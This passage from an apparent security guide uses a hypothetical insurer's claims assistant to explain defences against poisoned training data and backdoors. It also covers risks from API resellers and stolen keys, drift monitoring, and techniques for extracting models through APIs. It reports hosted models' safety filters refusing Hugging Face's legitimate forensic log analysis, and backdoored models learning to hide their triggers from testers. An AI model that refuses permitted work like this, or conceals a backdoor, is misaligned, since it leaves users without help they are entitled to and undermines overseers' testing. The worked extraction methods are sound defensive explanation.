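3. Limit how much each source can contribute. If the team accepts at most ten documents from any website, an attacker with 250 needs 25 websites. For saved conversations, the limit should apply to each customer. This check misses an attacker who comments on thousands of sites or opens many accounts. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments from web pages or filtering them separately, which closes that route more directly.

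4. Remove duplicates and near-duplicates. This catches an attacker who pastes the same text hundreds of times. It would hardly affect Hu and colleagues' attack, for which a language model wrote documents on 10,000 topics in up to 50 styles, such as forum answers and manuals. Graf and colleagues included a filter for duplicate documents in their tests, and it made no difference to how many planted comments survived.

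5. Look for outliers. A program can flag nonsense, rare characters, and phrases that nearly always appear with the same unusual answer. In a set of 20,000 pairs, 100 answers with the same unknown bank account number should stand out immediately. Well-written false claims do not. When Graf and colleagues examined data that a language model had rewritten to improve it, the rewriting had removed nonsense triggers but kept about two thirds of the false claims.

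6. Test for triggers after training, with questions that were not in the training data. The team asks each question with and without a list of suspicious phrases from the fifth check and the insurer's own names and formats, and compares the answers. It can also add a harmless trigger of its own to a copy of the data, to see whether the earlier checks find it. These tests miss every trigger that nobody thinks of.

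An attacker who copies one strange sentence 250 times fails the third, fourth or fifth check, but one who writes varied, ordinary prose on many websites before the snapshot can pass all six. The choice of sources therefore matters more than any filter. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* sorts the 22 parts of The Pile by whether people review what goes in, and rates seven as open to false information from users, including general web pages, GitHub and video subtitles. It counts Wikipedia among the safer parts, which understates the risk from the snapshot attack.

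The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests training several models on different data and comparing them, which an insurer that only fine-tunes can afford to do. The insurer could train one adapter on all its data and another without the public dataset, then run both on real questions. If a customer's letter contains a trigger from the public dataset, only the first adapter should give the strange answer, so the team would notice the attack the first time someone used it. The comparison can't expose a backdoor in Answer-8B itself, because both adapters depend on the same base model.

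### Why the remedy is often retraining

A team can delete a malicious package, but training spreads the effect of a poisoned document across many weights, which also hold what the model learned from other data. Graf and colleagues warn that dealing with poisoned pretraining data may require retraining the model from scratch.

Further training on clean data is cheaper and sometimes removes the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on clean text, the backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. But anyone who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether the backdoor is gone, and even knowing the trigger doesn't guarantee removal. When Hubinger and colleagues trained their models against inputs that provoked the bad behaviour, the models learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to detect.

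How much work the insurer has to do depends on where the poison entered. If it was in the fine-tuning data, the team can remove the bad source, go back to the clean base model and train a new adapter, which is a small job. The team needs records of which data went into which adapter, because retraining on the same data would bring the backdoor back. If the poison was in Answer-8B, the insurer can't retrain it and has to wait for Fernhill or switch to another base model. The old adapter won't fit the new model, so the team has to fine-tune again and rebuild its tests.

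The assistant may have to stay in service meanwhile, and an undiscovered backdoor gives no warning. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend limiting what a model can do by restricting its permissions and requiring human approval for risky commands. The claims assistant runs no commands, but it could still give out a false account number. Its software can take every bank account number from the insurer's payment database and block any answer that contains a different one, whatever phrase the customer's letter contained.

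## Relying on a model behind someone else's API

The claims assistant sends its hardest questions to a hosted model. The insurer never holds the model's weights, so it can't hash, scan or retrain the model. The insurer sees only the requests it sends and the responses it receives, and several other companies may handle both along the way.

### One request, there and back

Suppose a customer asks whether her policy covers a windscreen that cracked in a hire car in Spain. The insurer's program adds the relevant policy passages to her question, along with her name and claim number. The gateway attaches the provider's access key and sends everything to the provider. The provider checks the key, runs the prompt through its safety filters, generates an answer and counts the tokens for the bill. The answer returns by the same route.

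Some companies add a reseller, also called a relay or router, which sells access to many providers' models through one account. The gateway sends the request to the reseller, which usually forwards it to the provider using its own key.

Encryption protects each connection separately, so it does not hide the request from anyone on this route. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that a router has to decrypt the request before forwarding it, which means it has access to the full text. According to *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026), no provider cryptographically protects messages all the way from the customer to the model. An answer that somebody edited on the way back therefore looks the same to the customer as an unedited one.

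| Who handles the request | What they can read | What they can change | What they can log | How they can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer's program and gateway | Everything, including the provider's key | The prompt, the choice of model and the answer | Every conversation | Login checks, filters and rate limits |
| A reseller, if there is one | The prompt and the answer | The model, the instructions, the answer and the reported token count | Everything, without the insurer noticing | It can close the account or go out of business |
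| The provider | The prompt and the answer | The model, its settings and its filters | Everything, though a contract can set limits | Safety filters, usage limits, suspension or an outage |
| The provider's suppliers | Anything from account details to full prompts, depending on their job | Possibly the answer, if they run the servers | Whatever passes through their systems | A cloud outage |

Attackers also target gateways that companies run themselves, as in the two LiteLLM compromises. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* that intruders used gateways connected to Amazon's model-hosting service to mine cryptocurrency.

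Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced on 2 December that customers can run Anthropic's Claude models inside their own data centres. This could keep customers' queries on their own premises, but the contract would still have to settle who may log the queries and who may replace the model.

### Leaks at a supplier and between customers

A provider's suppliers can leak data even if they never handle prompts. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) describes a break-in at Mixpanel, an analytics company that tracked use of the website where developers manage their OpenAI accounts. Mixpanel discovered the attack on 9 November 2025 and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI published its notice the next day.

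The attacker had exported names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account numbers. The data contained no prompts, answers, passwords or API keys, so OpenAI did not advise customers to replace their keys. It warned them about phishing instead, because someone who knows which of the insurer's developers uses OpenAI can send that developer a convincing message about a billing problem. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, and in December it corrected the notice to add that the break-in had also affected some ChatGPT users.

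An insurer that had listed every company handling its prompts would have missed Mixpanel, so it should also ask the provider which suppliers hold account details for the insurer's staff.

Flaws at a hosting service can expose one customer's data to another. In January 2024 the security company Wiz reported such a flaw to Replicate, a service that runs models uploaded by its customers. Wiz uploaded a model containing its own code and used it to reach a queue inside Replicate's systems that held many customers' requests. An attacker could have used the queue to read other customers' prompts and alter their results. Replicate fixed the flaw, and nobody found evidence that attackers had used it.

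A customer of Replicate could not have prevented this, but it could have sent less data. The windscreen question can be answered from the policy wording and the country, without the policyholder's name. The insurer's program can replace the name and claim number with placeholders before sending the request and restore them in the answer.

### Stolen keys and other people's bills

Anyone who has an API key can run models at its owner's expense. Security companies call this LLMjacking. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) put the potential cost at over $100,000 a day. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published in November with Google's incident-response unit Mandiant, describes the current trade in stolen access. According to David's *LLMjacking* (2026), Google found victims with more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and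 some whose total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access.

Small companies are at risk too. IBM's *LLMjacking* mentions a startup whose bill, normally $180 a month, reached $82,000 in two days. These are extreme cases, and the figures don't show what a typical victim loses. But the attack is common. Business Standard (2026) reports that CrowdStrike, a security company, found that running up a victim's AI bill was the most frequent way of doing damage in the past year, among those listed in a public catalogue of attacks on AI.

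Attackers find keys by breaking into cloud accounts and by scanning the internet for model servers without a password. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) describes how they then check which models the account can use and sometimes try to switch on others the victim never enabled. An insurer can therefore receive a bill for a provider's most expensive model even if it doesn't use that model.

Many thieves resell the access. They put a proxy server in front of several stolen accounts, so buyers never see the keys. David says that one service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, and that Google believes it runs on stolen keys. Its customers send their prompts through a criminal's server and may lose service whenever a victim notices the bill.

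Honest resellers can also end up using leaked keys. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, and other people used it to generate 100 million tokens. They also set up poorly secured decoy servers, which attracted 2 billion tokens of traffic. That traffic included 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 sessions the agent was set to act without asking its user, so an altered answer could have led it to run a command on that person's computer.

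### When the model changes without notice

A provider can replace or adjust a hosted model without changing its name. The best-known measurement of such changes is in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which tested how well the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 could identify primes among 1,000 numbers, half of them prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about the same as random guessing. The older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same period.

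The prompt included an instruction for the models to reason step by step. GPT-4 did so in March, and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June it skipped the reasoning, its answers averaged four characters, and it labeled about 99% of the numbers composite (not prime). Without the instruction, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%, so most of the loss with the instruction came from the missing steps.

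*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objects that this was a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. It responds to the first version of the study, which tested only prime numbers. The critics tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". Neither really checked for divisors, so the change in their usual guess looked like a decline in ability when tested only on primes.

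Chen and colleagues' revised test includes composite numbers and still shows a large fall in GPT-4's accuracy. This is probably because they picked the composites at random, so more than half were even and easy to recognise, whereas the critics used only composites with no factor below 30. The critics are right that the study doesn't show GPT-4 losing mathematical ability. But as they also say, a product built on particular prompts can break just as badly when only the model's behaviour changes.

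OpenAI let developers request dated snapshots of both versions by name, although Cesarano and Monperrus cite this case as one in which users had no earlier version to go back to. OpenAI kept the snapshots for only a few months.

### Testing which model answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs nothing except a model's answers. The tester sends the same prompts several times to the API and to a trusted copy of the model. A program then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. It averages these counts within each set of answers and between the two sets, and calculates a gap:

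gap = similarity within the trusted set + similarity within the API's set − 2 × similarity between the sets

Suppose two answers from the same set match at 12 positions on average. If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should also match at about 12, and the gap is 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0. If they match at only 9, the gap is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. Chance can produce a small gap, so the program shuffles the answers between the sets many times and recalculates the gap each time. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the program reports a difference.

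With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that Gao and colleagues had altered, for example by quantizing them. In summer 2024 they tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta released. The test can't show why, but a provider may have compressed the model to save money, watermarked its output, or made a mistake in the settings.

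The insurer has no trusted copy of a closed model such as GPT-6. It can instead save a set of answers from the provider's official API on the day it approves the model, and compare later answers with them. The comparison detects a change but can't prove that the original answers came from the advertised model.

#### What resellers deliver

In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to well-known models using the seller's own keys and don't disclose where requests go. They found 17 such services in 187 academic papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 had shut down by the time of writing.

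The researchers tested 24 models across three of the services with LLMmap, a tool that compares a model's answers to selected prompts with profiles of known models. Eleven of the 24 matched a different model from the one advertised. Two services that sold GPT-5 returned answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In tests on known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest services, and at that rate fewer than one of the eleven mismatches would be a false alarm. However, four of the eleven matched a larger or newer relative of the advertised model, which a dishonest seller would have little reason to supply, so some of these may be mix-ups between similar models.

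Confirming the model's identity is not enough either. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its own profile at all three services, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions averaged about 37%, compared with 83.82% through Google's official API. The services may have changed the model's settings or instructions. The insurer should therefore test how well the model answers the kinds of questions the insurer will ask, as well as checking its identity.

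Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report the newest measurements in *What the Middleman Delivers*. They tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with questions that the real models answered correctly and cheaper ones often missed, then compared each reseller's accuracy with the official API's. Accuracy differed significantly for at least one model at seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. A difference this large between the two groups would appear by chance about 7% of the time, so the link with price is suggestive but not conclusive.

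Paying the official price did not guarantee the same results as the official model. One reseller that charged that price matched the official Astra in the first round but fell almost 25 percentage points short in the second, 11 to 18 days later. Across both rounds, 7 of the 35 combinations of reseller and model gained or lost a warning, so a single test soon goes out of date.

Wu and colleagues also found that five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for the same request. If the windscreen question and its policy passages came to 2,000 tokens, the smallest surplus would more than triple the reported input. At one of the five, the researchers could compare the account balance before and after, and they found that the reseller had charged for the extra tokens. The price per token was as advertised, so an insurer checking only the price would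 not have noticed the extra charge.

Each of the three methods misses some substitutions:

| Method | What the tester needs | What it missed in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Answers from a trusted source | About 19% of substituted models in Zhang and colleagues' trial |
| LLMmap | Profiles of known models | 5% of substituted models in the same trial |
| Wu and colleagues' questions | Access to the official API | 96% of simulated cases in which the smaller GPT-6 Luna answered a quarter of Astra's questions |

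A reseller that recognises a test can send it to the real model and send everything else to a cheaper one. Researchers cited by Wu and colleagues have trained a weaker model to imitate the fingerprint of a stronger one.

#### Resellers that attack their customers

Liu and colleagues looked for outright attacks by using 28 paid routers and 400 free ones with planted credentials. Nine of the 428 inserted malicious code into answers, and two routers waited for particular conditions before attacking. Another 17 touched the planted Amazon cloud credentials, and one stole cryptocurrency with a planted key. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) points out that this kind of attack works best on coding agents that act without approval.

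Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers from their resellers. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because if about 2% of resellers inject code, as in Liu and colleagues' sample, a group of 20 has a 65% chance of containing none. The samples also differed in that Wu and colleagues chose services that accept credit cards or PayPal, and their simple requests contained no credentials worth stealing. Four of their resellers did return tool calls (requests for the customer's software to take an action), even though the researchers had switched these off.

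*The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the router inside a hardware enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose software the customer can verify before sending anything. The prototype blocked all four router attacks the researchers tried. The enclave can't prevent the model provider from reading the prompt or changing the model. The insurer can avoid router attacks more simply by buying directly from the provider.

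### How many questions a monitor needs

The insurer can watch for changes by regularly asking the hosted model questions with known answers. How many it needs depends on how small a change it wants to notice. Suppose the model answers 84% of the test questions correctly, and the team wants to detect a fall to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and it wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size. Each sample then needs

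*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

questions, where *p*₁ is the old accuracy and *p*₂ the new one. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.84 and 0.80 for the two accuracies, this gives

7.84 × (0.1344 + 0.1600) / 0.0016 ≈ 1,440

The team needs 1,440 answers from the day it approved the model and another 1,440 for the comparison. Larger changes take far fewer:

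| Accuracy falls from 84% to | Questions in each sample |
|---|---|
| 82% | About 5,530 |
| 80% | About 1,440 |
| 74% | About 260 |
| 51% | About 28 |

A team with 28 questions could thus have caught GPT-4's change in 2023, but such a small set would miss many faults that matter. Anthropic's 2025 bug misrouted 16% of requests in its worst hour. If accuracy on those requests had been 25 percentage points lower, overall accuracy would have fallen by 4 points, and the team would have needed to ask the 1,440 questions during that hour to detect the drop.

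The formula assumes the answers are independent. Asking 288 questions five times each also produces 1,440 answers, but they contain less information, because a model that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again.

The team may need fewer questions if it uses the same ones in both samples, because it can then look only at the answers that changed. If 6% of the answers went from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by the same 4 points, and about 390 questions would be enough.

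A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise between two and three false alarms a year. The team can reduce this to about one in twenty years by lowering the rate to 0.1%, but each independent sample then needs about 3,140 questions. The team would use fewer questions by keeping the 5% rate and repeating the test with new questions after an alarm, before anyone changes the assistant.

### Refusals and outages

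A hosted model can also refuse legitimate work. After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. It first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the log contained real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

Hugging Face switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in it never left the company. Hugging Face still supports safety filters on hosted models, but it advises defenders to choose and test a model before an incident that they can run themselves. An insurer that started looking for a model during a break-in would have to download it, test it and find hardware for it while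 the intruder was still active.

The claims assistant could run into the same problem in ordinary use. Customers describe assaults, arson and fatal accidents, and a filter may block some of these descriptions. If the insurer tests the model only on claims for cracked windscreens, it won't discover the problem until a customer with a much more serious claim gets no answer.

Providers can also suspend an account, reach capacity or go offline. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI may suspend accounts that use its API from unsupported countries, which could affect staff who travel. Sharing a gateway with other companies adds another risk, and *Cooldown Landmines* (2026) is about attacks in which one customer interferes with others. Many gateways temporarily stop using a provider after repeated errors, so a customer who deliberately caused errors might cut off everyone who shares that connection.

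### What to require in the contract and in the code

The contract should give the insurer a dated model version for a minimum period, and notice before the provider retires it. The code should request that version by name and record which version answered. Pinning a version only delays the switch to a new one, so the team should run its test questions on the next version while the old one is still available. It also has to keep monitoring the pinned version, because faults like Anthropic's can make answers worse without a new release.

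A retention limit reduces what a breach can expose. If the assistant sends 500 questions a day, a provider that keeps them for 30 days holds 15,000, and one that keeps them for a year holds 182,500. The insurer should set the same limit for its gateway's logs, or conversations the provider has deleted will remain there. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, its edition of the Australian-led guidance, advises organisations to ensure suppliers report incidents when they discover them. The contract should set a reporting deadline in hours that also covers the provider's own suppliers, since OpenAI received the Mixpanel data 16 days after Mixpanel noticed the attack.

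Each system needs its own key with its own spending cap. If the assistant normally costs $200 a day, a daily cap of $600 allows for a busy day and keeps a thief's spending far below $100,000. The provider has to enforce the cap, because a thief with the key can bypass the insurer's gateway. IBM mentions thefts that exceeded usage caps, so the insurer should ask whether the provider stops requests at the limit or only sends a warning, and who pays for any excess. A thief must not be able to use the key to raise the cap or enable new models.

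Anyone who uses up the $600 cap also shuts down the assistant, but an alert at $300 gives the team time to replace the key first. Morin recommends that both security staff and the finance department investigate sudden cost increases. If developers' test programs used separate keys, a key stolen from one of them would not affect customers.

The insurer's code should also reject any tool call that the insurer has not explicitly allowed, wherever the answer came from. Liu and colleagues tested a similar rule, which blocks everything not on an approved list. If the insurer uses a reseller, it should choose one that documents its route and lets the insurer use its own key with the provider.

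The fallback could be a second provider's model or the insurer's own Answer-8B. It should not depend on the same cloud or gateway account as the main model. It also has to pass the same test questions, because prompts written for one model may work badly on another. Several times a year, the team should switch real traffic to the fallback for an hour and check the answers. If the fallback fails too, or both models refuse a question, the assistant should transfer the customer to a claims handler. The team should practise this handover during the same hour.

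## How a model is copied through its API

Like the insurer with its hosted model, the claims assistant's customers can't see the weights, but they can collect answers and use them for model extraction. Copying a small scoring model can take as few as three questions, while the campaigns Anthropic reported against Claude used millions.

### Three goals for a copy

A copy can resemble the original in different ways. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish three goals. In the table, O is the original, C is the copy, and *y* is the correct answer for an input *x*:

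| Goal | What the attacker wants | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | The copy gives the correct answer as often as possible | Maximise Pr[C(*x*) = *y*] |
| Fidelity | The copy gives the original's answer as often as possible on a chosen range of inputs, including its mistakes | Maximise Pr[C(*x*) = O(*x*)] |
| Functional equivalence | The copy gives the original's answer on every possible input | C(*x*) = O(*x*) for all *x* |

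Suppose the insurer has a model that sorts letters into claims and complaints. On ten test letters, it gets letters 1 to 8 right and letters 9 and 10 wrong. A copy that gets only letters 1 and 2 wrong has the same accuracy, 80%, but agrees with the original on only six letters. A copy that made no mistakes would agree on eight. To reach 100% fidelity, a copy has to get letters 9 and 10 wrong, as the original does. In general, two models that are each right on a share *a* of the inputs may agree on a share as small as 2*a* − 1.

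A copy that matches the original on all ten letters may still sort an eleventh differently, such as one written in Polish, so it isn't necessarily functionally equivalent.

A rival who wants to sell a similar service needs an accurate copy, but an attacker who wants to exploit the original's mistakes needs fidelity, meaning a copy that makes the same mistakes. Nobody can recover the exact weights from answers alone, because different weights can produce the same answers. In a common type of network, for instance, doubling all the weights that feed into one unit, including its bias, and halving those that come out of it leaves the network's answers unchanged.

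A copy trained on the original's answers rarely agrees with it on every input. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the same labelled pictures of clothes. The models agreed on 93.4% of the test pictures and 67.1% of pictures altered to mislead a model. Fixing every random choice in training raised agreement on the test pictures only to 93.7%, because the graphics chips still rounded numbers slightly differently each time.

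### Solving for a small model

For some small models, an attacker can calculate the weights instead of training a copy. Suppose the insurer uses a model to decide which claims it can pay without a human check. It has two inputs, the number of years the customer has held the policy (*x*₁) and the size of the claim in thousands of dollars (*x*₂). It is a logistic regression, which calculates the probability that the claim is safe to pay as

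*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*))

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the bias *b* are secret. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how to find them if the API returns the probability. The attacker converts each probability into log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which undoes the exponential and leaves a simple sum:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

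Three queries are then enough:

| Query (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.7311 | 1 | *b* = 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9526 | 3 | *w*₁ = 3 − 1 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | *w*₂ = 0 − 1 = −1 |

The attacker can now calculate every other answer without querying the API. For example, a one-year customer who claims $1,000 has log-odds of 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, which is a probability of 0.8808.

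A model with *d* inputs has *d* weights and one bias, so copying it takes *d* + 1 queries, provided that none of them is redundant. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most to copy the models of this kind that they tested, which would have cost less than $0.10 on Google's service at the time. The number doesn't depend on how much data the owner used for training, so copying the insurer's payment model would still take three queries if it had been trained on a million old claims.

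"Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs" also tests the attack on Amazon's service, using models the researchers had trained in their own accounts. Copying a model that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost $0.07. The copy matched the original on every input they tested.

#### Rounded scores and bare decisions

An attacker can still copy a model when its API rounds the probabilities. If the insurer's API gave two decimals, the three answers would be 0.73, 0.95 and 0.50. The attacker would calculate a bias of 0.995 and weights of 1.950 and −0.995, all within 3% of the true values. With one decimal, the second answer would become 1.0, whose log-odds are infinite, so the attacker would have to choose other inputs. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests on models with several classes, rounding to four or five decimals had no effect. Rounding to two or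 three weakened the attack, but it still worked much better than one that used only the predicted class.

If the API returns only "pay" or "check", the attacker can look for the claim amount at which the decision changes. Suppose the model returns "pay" when the probability is above 50%. For a new customer, the attacker tries a claim of $5,000, then $2,500 if the answer is "check", and keeps halving the range. After about 14 queries, the attacker finds that the limit is $1,000. Another 14 queries show that the limit for someone who has been a customer for one year is $3,000. The limit therefore rises by $2,000 a year, and the attacker knows the decision for every customer.

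The attacker still doesn't know the probabilities, since a model with a bias of 2 and weights of 4 and −2 would make the same decisions, but someone planning a false claim hardly needs them. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average to find such boundaries in the models they tested, 50 times as many as they needed to solve the equations. At Google's price of $0.50 per thousand queries, that came to only about a dollar.

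#### Why larger networks resist

A neural network has more unknowns, and its equations are not simple sums, so the attacker has to search for a solution step by step. Tramèr and colleagues copied a small network with 2,225 unknowns almost perfectly using 11,125 queries, or five per unknown. Jagielski and colleagues later calculated the weights of networks with one hidden layer directly, by finding the inputs at which each unit switches on or off. Their method needed answers with about 16 significant digits.

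Some networks are practically impossible to copy exactly by querying them. Jagielski and colleagues describe one whose output changes only in a tiny region of its input space, which an attacker may have to find by trial and error. If the network has 30 units and each input can take 256 values, the search could take about 10²⁴ queries.

These methods don't work on a whole language model because it is far larger, takes words rather than freely adjustable numbers as input, and gives less precise answers. However, its last layer is simpler than the rest.

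### Recovering the last layer of a language model

To choose the next token, a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score. It first condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector, then multiplies that vector by a matrix of weights:

scores = *W* × hidden vector

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector. Meta's LLaMA 7B, for example, scores 32,000 tokens from a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers. This means the scores can't vary freely, and the restriction reveals how long the hidden vector is. Here are the scores from an imaginary model with four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers:

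| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Prompt 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Prompt 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The third row is the sum of the first two. Any further prompt would also give a weighted mixture of those two rows, because every row comes from only two hidden numbers. The smallest number of rows that can be mixed to produce all the others is called the rank of the table. An attacker who collects enough rows can calculate the rank, which equals the length of the hidden vector, known as the model's hidden width.

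In practice, rounding errors keep the rows from being exact mixtures, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop between real variation and rounding noise. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested this on six open models of known width and got five of the widths right to within one. For the smallest model, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, and the model turned out to use only 757 dimensions.

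#### What the attack recovered in 2024

Commercial APIs didn't return all the scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but it also let users raise any token's score, a feature called logit bias. Carlini and colleagues raised the scores of four unlikely tokens at a time until they appeared in the top five, compared them with a fifth token that was always there, and subtracted the amount they had added. This gave them four scores per query. For a model with a width of 2,048, the attack needs scores for slightly more than 2,048 tokens on each of as many prompts, or just over a million queries.

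OpenAI gave permission for the tests, which covered five models available in January 2024, and confirmed that all five widths were correct:

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
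| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Carlini and colleagues withheld two widths at OpenAI's request. But Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, had independently discovered the same weakness and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096. They also noted that honest customers could use a model's scores to detect some unannounced changes to it.

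The stolen layer is a small part of a model, with about 131 million weights in LLaMA 7B, less than 2% of the total. The attacker also gets the matrix only in a scrambled form. If the provider doubled one column of *W* and halved the matching hidden number, every score would stay the same, so the attacker can't tell from the scores which version the provider uses. The attack works only on the last layer because the earlier ones aren't simple multiplications. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for what they recovered, except to learn the model's width, which gives a rough idea of its size.

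#### How the APIs changed

The researchers' blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), describes how companies responded to the attack. The researchers notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted requests that combined logit bias with log-probabilities, which made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

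APIs still differ in what they return. According to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), OpenAI returns no probabilities for GPT-5 and Anthropic returns none at all, while Google's Gemini and OpenAI's chat-completions interface return up to 20 per token. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used just 20 to work out which number format a model uses for its calculations.

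The newest attack needs only the log-probability of each token the model writes. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's width by using unusual prompts that make it choose among very many tokens, then collecting answers until the same tokens have appeared for many prompts. Across 32 open models, the estimates were wrong by 23% on average, and four were exact. For models with billions of weights, the attack takes more than 200 billion tokens. That would cost over $200,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, so few attackers would exploit the weakness, although it still exists.

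### Training an imitation on the answers

A company that wants a rival's abilities doesn't need its weights. Distillation can pass those abilities from the rival's model (the teacher) to its own (the student). A competitor could copy the claims assistant in three steps:

1. **Choose the prompts.** The competitor can take questions from its own customers, use public datasets, or have a model write them. Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, simulated a more selective attacker with between 100 and 2,000 queries to GPT-4.1. It picks out the medical, financial or legal terms in each answer and next asks about the ones its student is least sure of.

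2. **Collect the answers.** The competitor sends the prompts to the API and saves each answer with its question. It may discard answers that are wrong or badly formatted.

3. **Train the student.** The competitor usually starts from an open-weight model and adjusts its weights to make the collected answers more likely.

The training in the third step minimises

loss = −Σ ln P(next token of the answer | question and answer so far)

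where P is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. Suppose the answer has two tokens, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. The loss is 0.69 + 2.30, or about 3.0. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.33, and the student will now usually write the same answer.

The competitor can copy everything the teacher does or just one skill. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) consider a narrow copy the more relevant threat to an API, because it needs fewer queries and can target the most valuable skill. The campaigns against Claude fit this pattern, concentrating on reasoning, coding and tool use.

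#### What text reveals without probabilities

If the API returns probabilities, the student can learn from them too. The answer "covered" alone doesn't show whether the teacher gave it a probability near 1 or one barely above that of "not covered". Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Caliber* that a student can learn from far fewer queries with full scores than with labels alone, because the scores show how similarly the teacher treats the alternatives.

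When an API doesn't return probabilities, a copier can estimate them by sending the same prompt repeatedly, but this is slow. If the teacher model returns "covered" 70% of the time, measuring that share with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,100 responses.

Hiding probabilities doesn't prevent copying, though, because complete answers can teach the copy more than the scores do. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, compared three ways of copying a Qwen3 model's skill at mathematics. Training on only the top scores recovered 12% of what they call its private capability. Training on all the scores recovered 56%, even though the gap between the two models' probabilities had closed by 99%. Training on text the original model wrote recovered 96%.

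The likely reason is that the scores came from fixed prompts, whereas a written solution also shows how the teacher gets from the problem to the result. The experiment used one teacher and one subject, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere, but it does show that high fidelity on one set of texts doesn't guarantee the same ability.

#### Why reasoning traces are valuable

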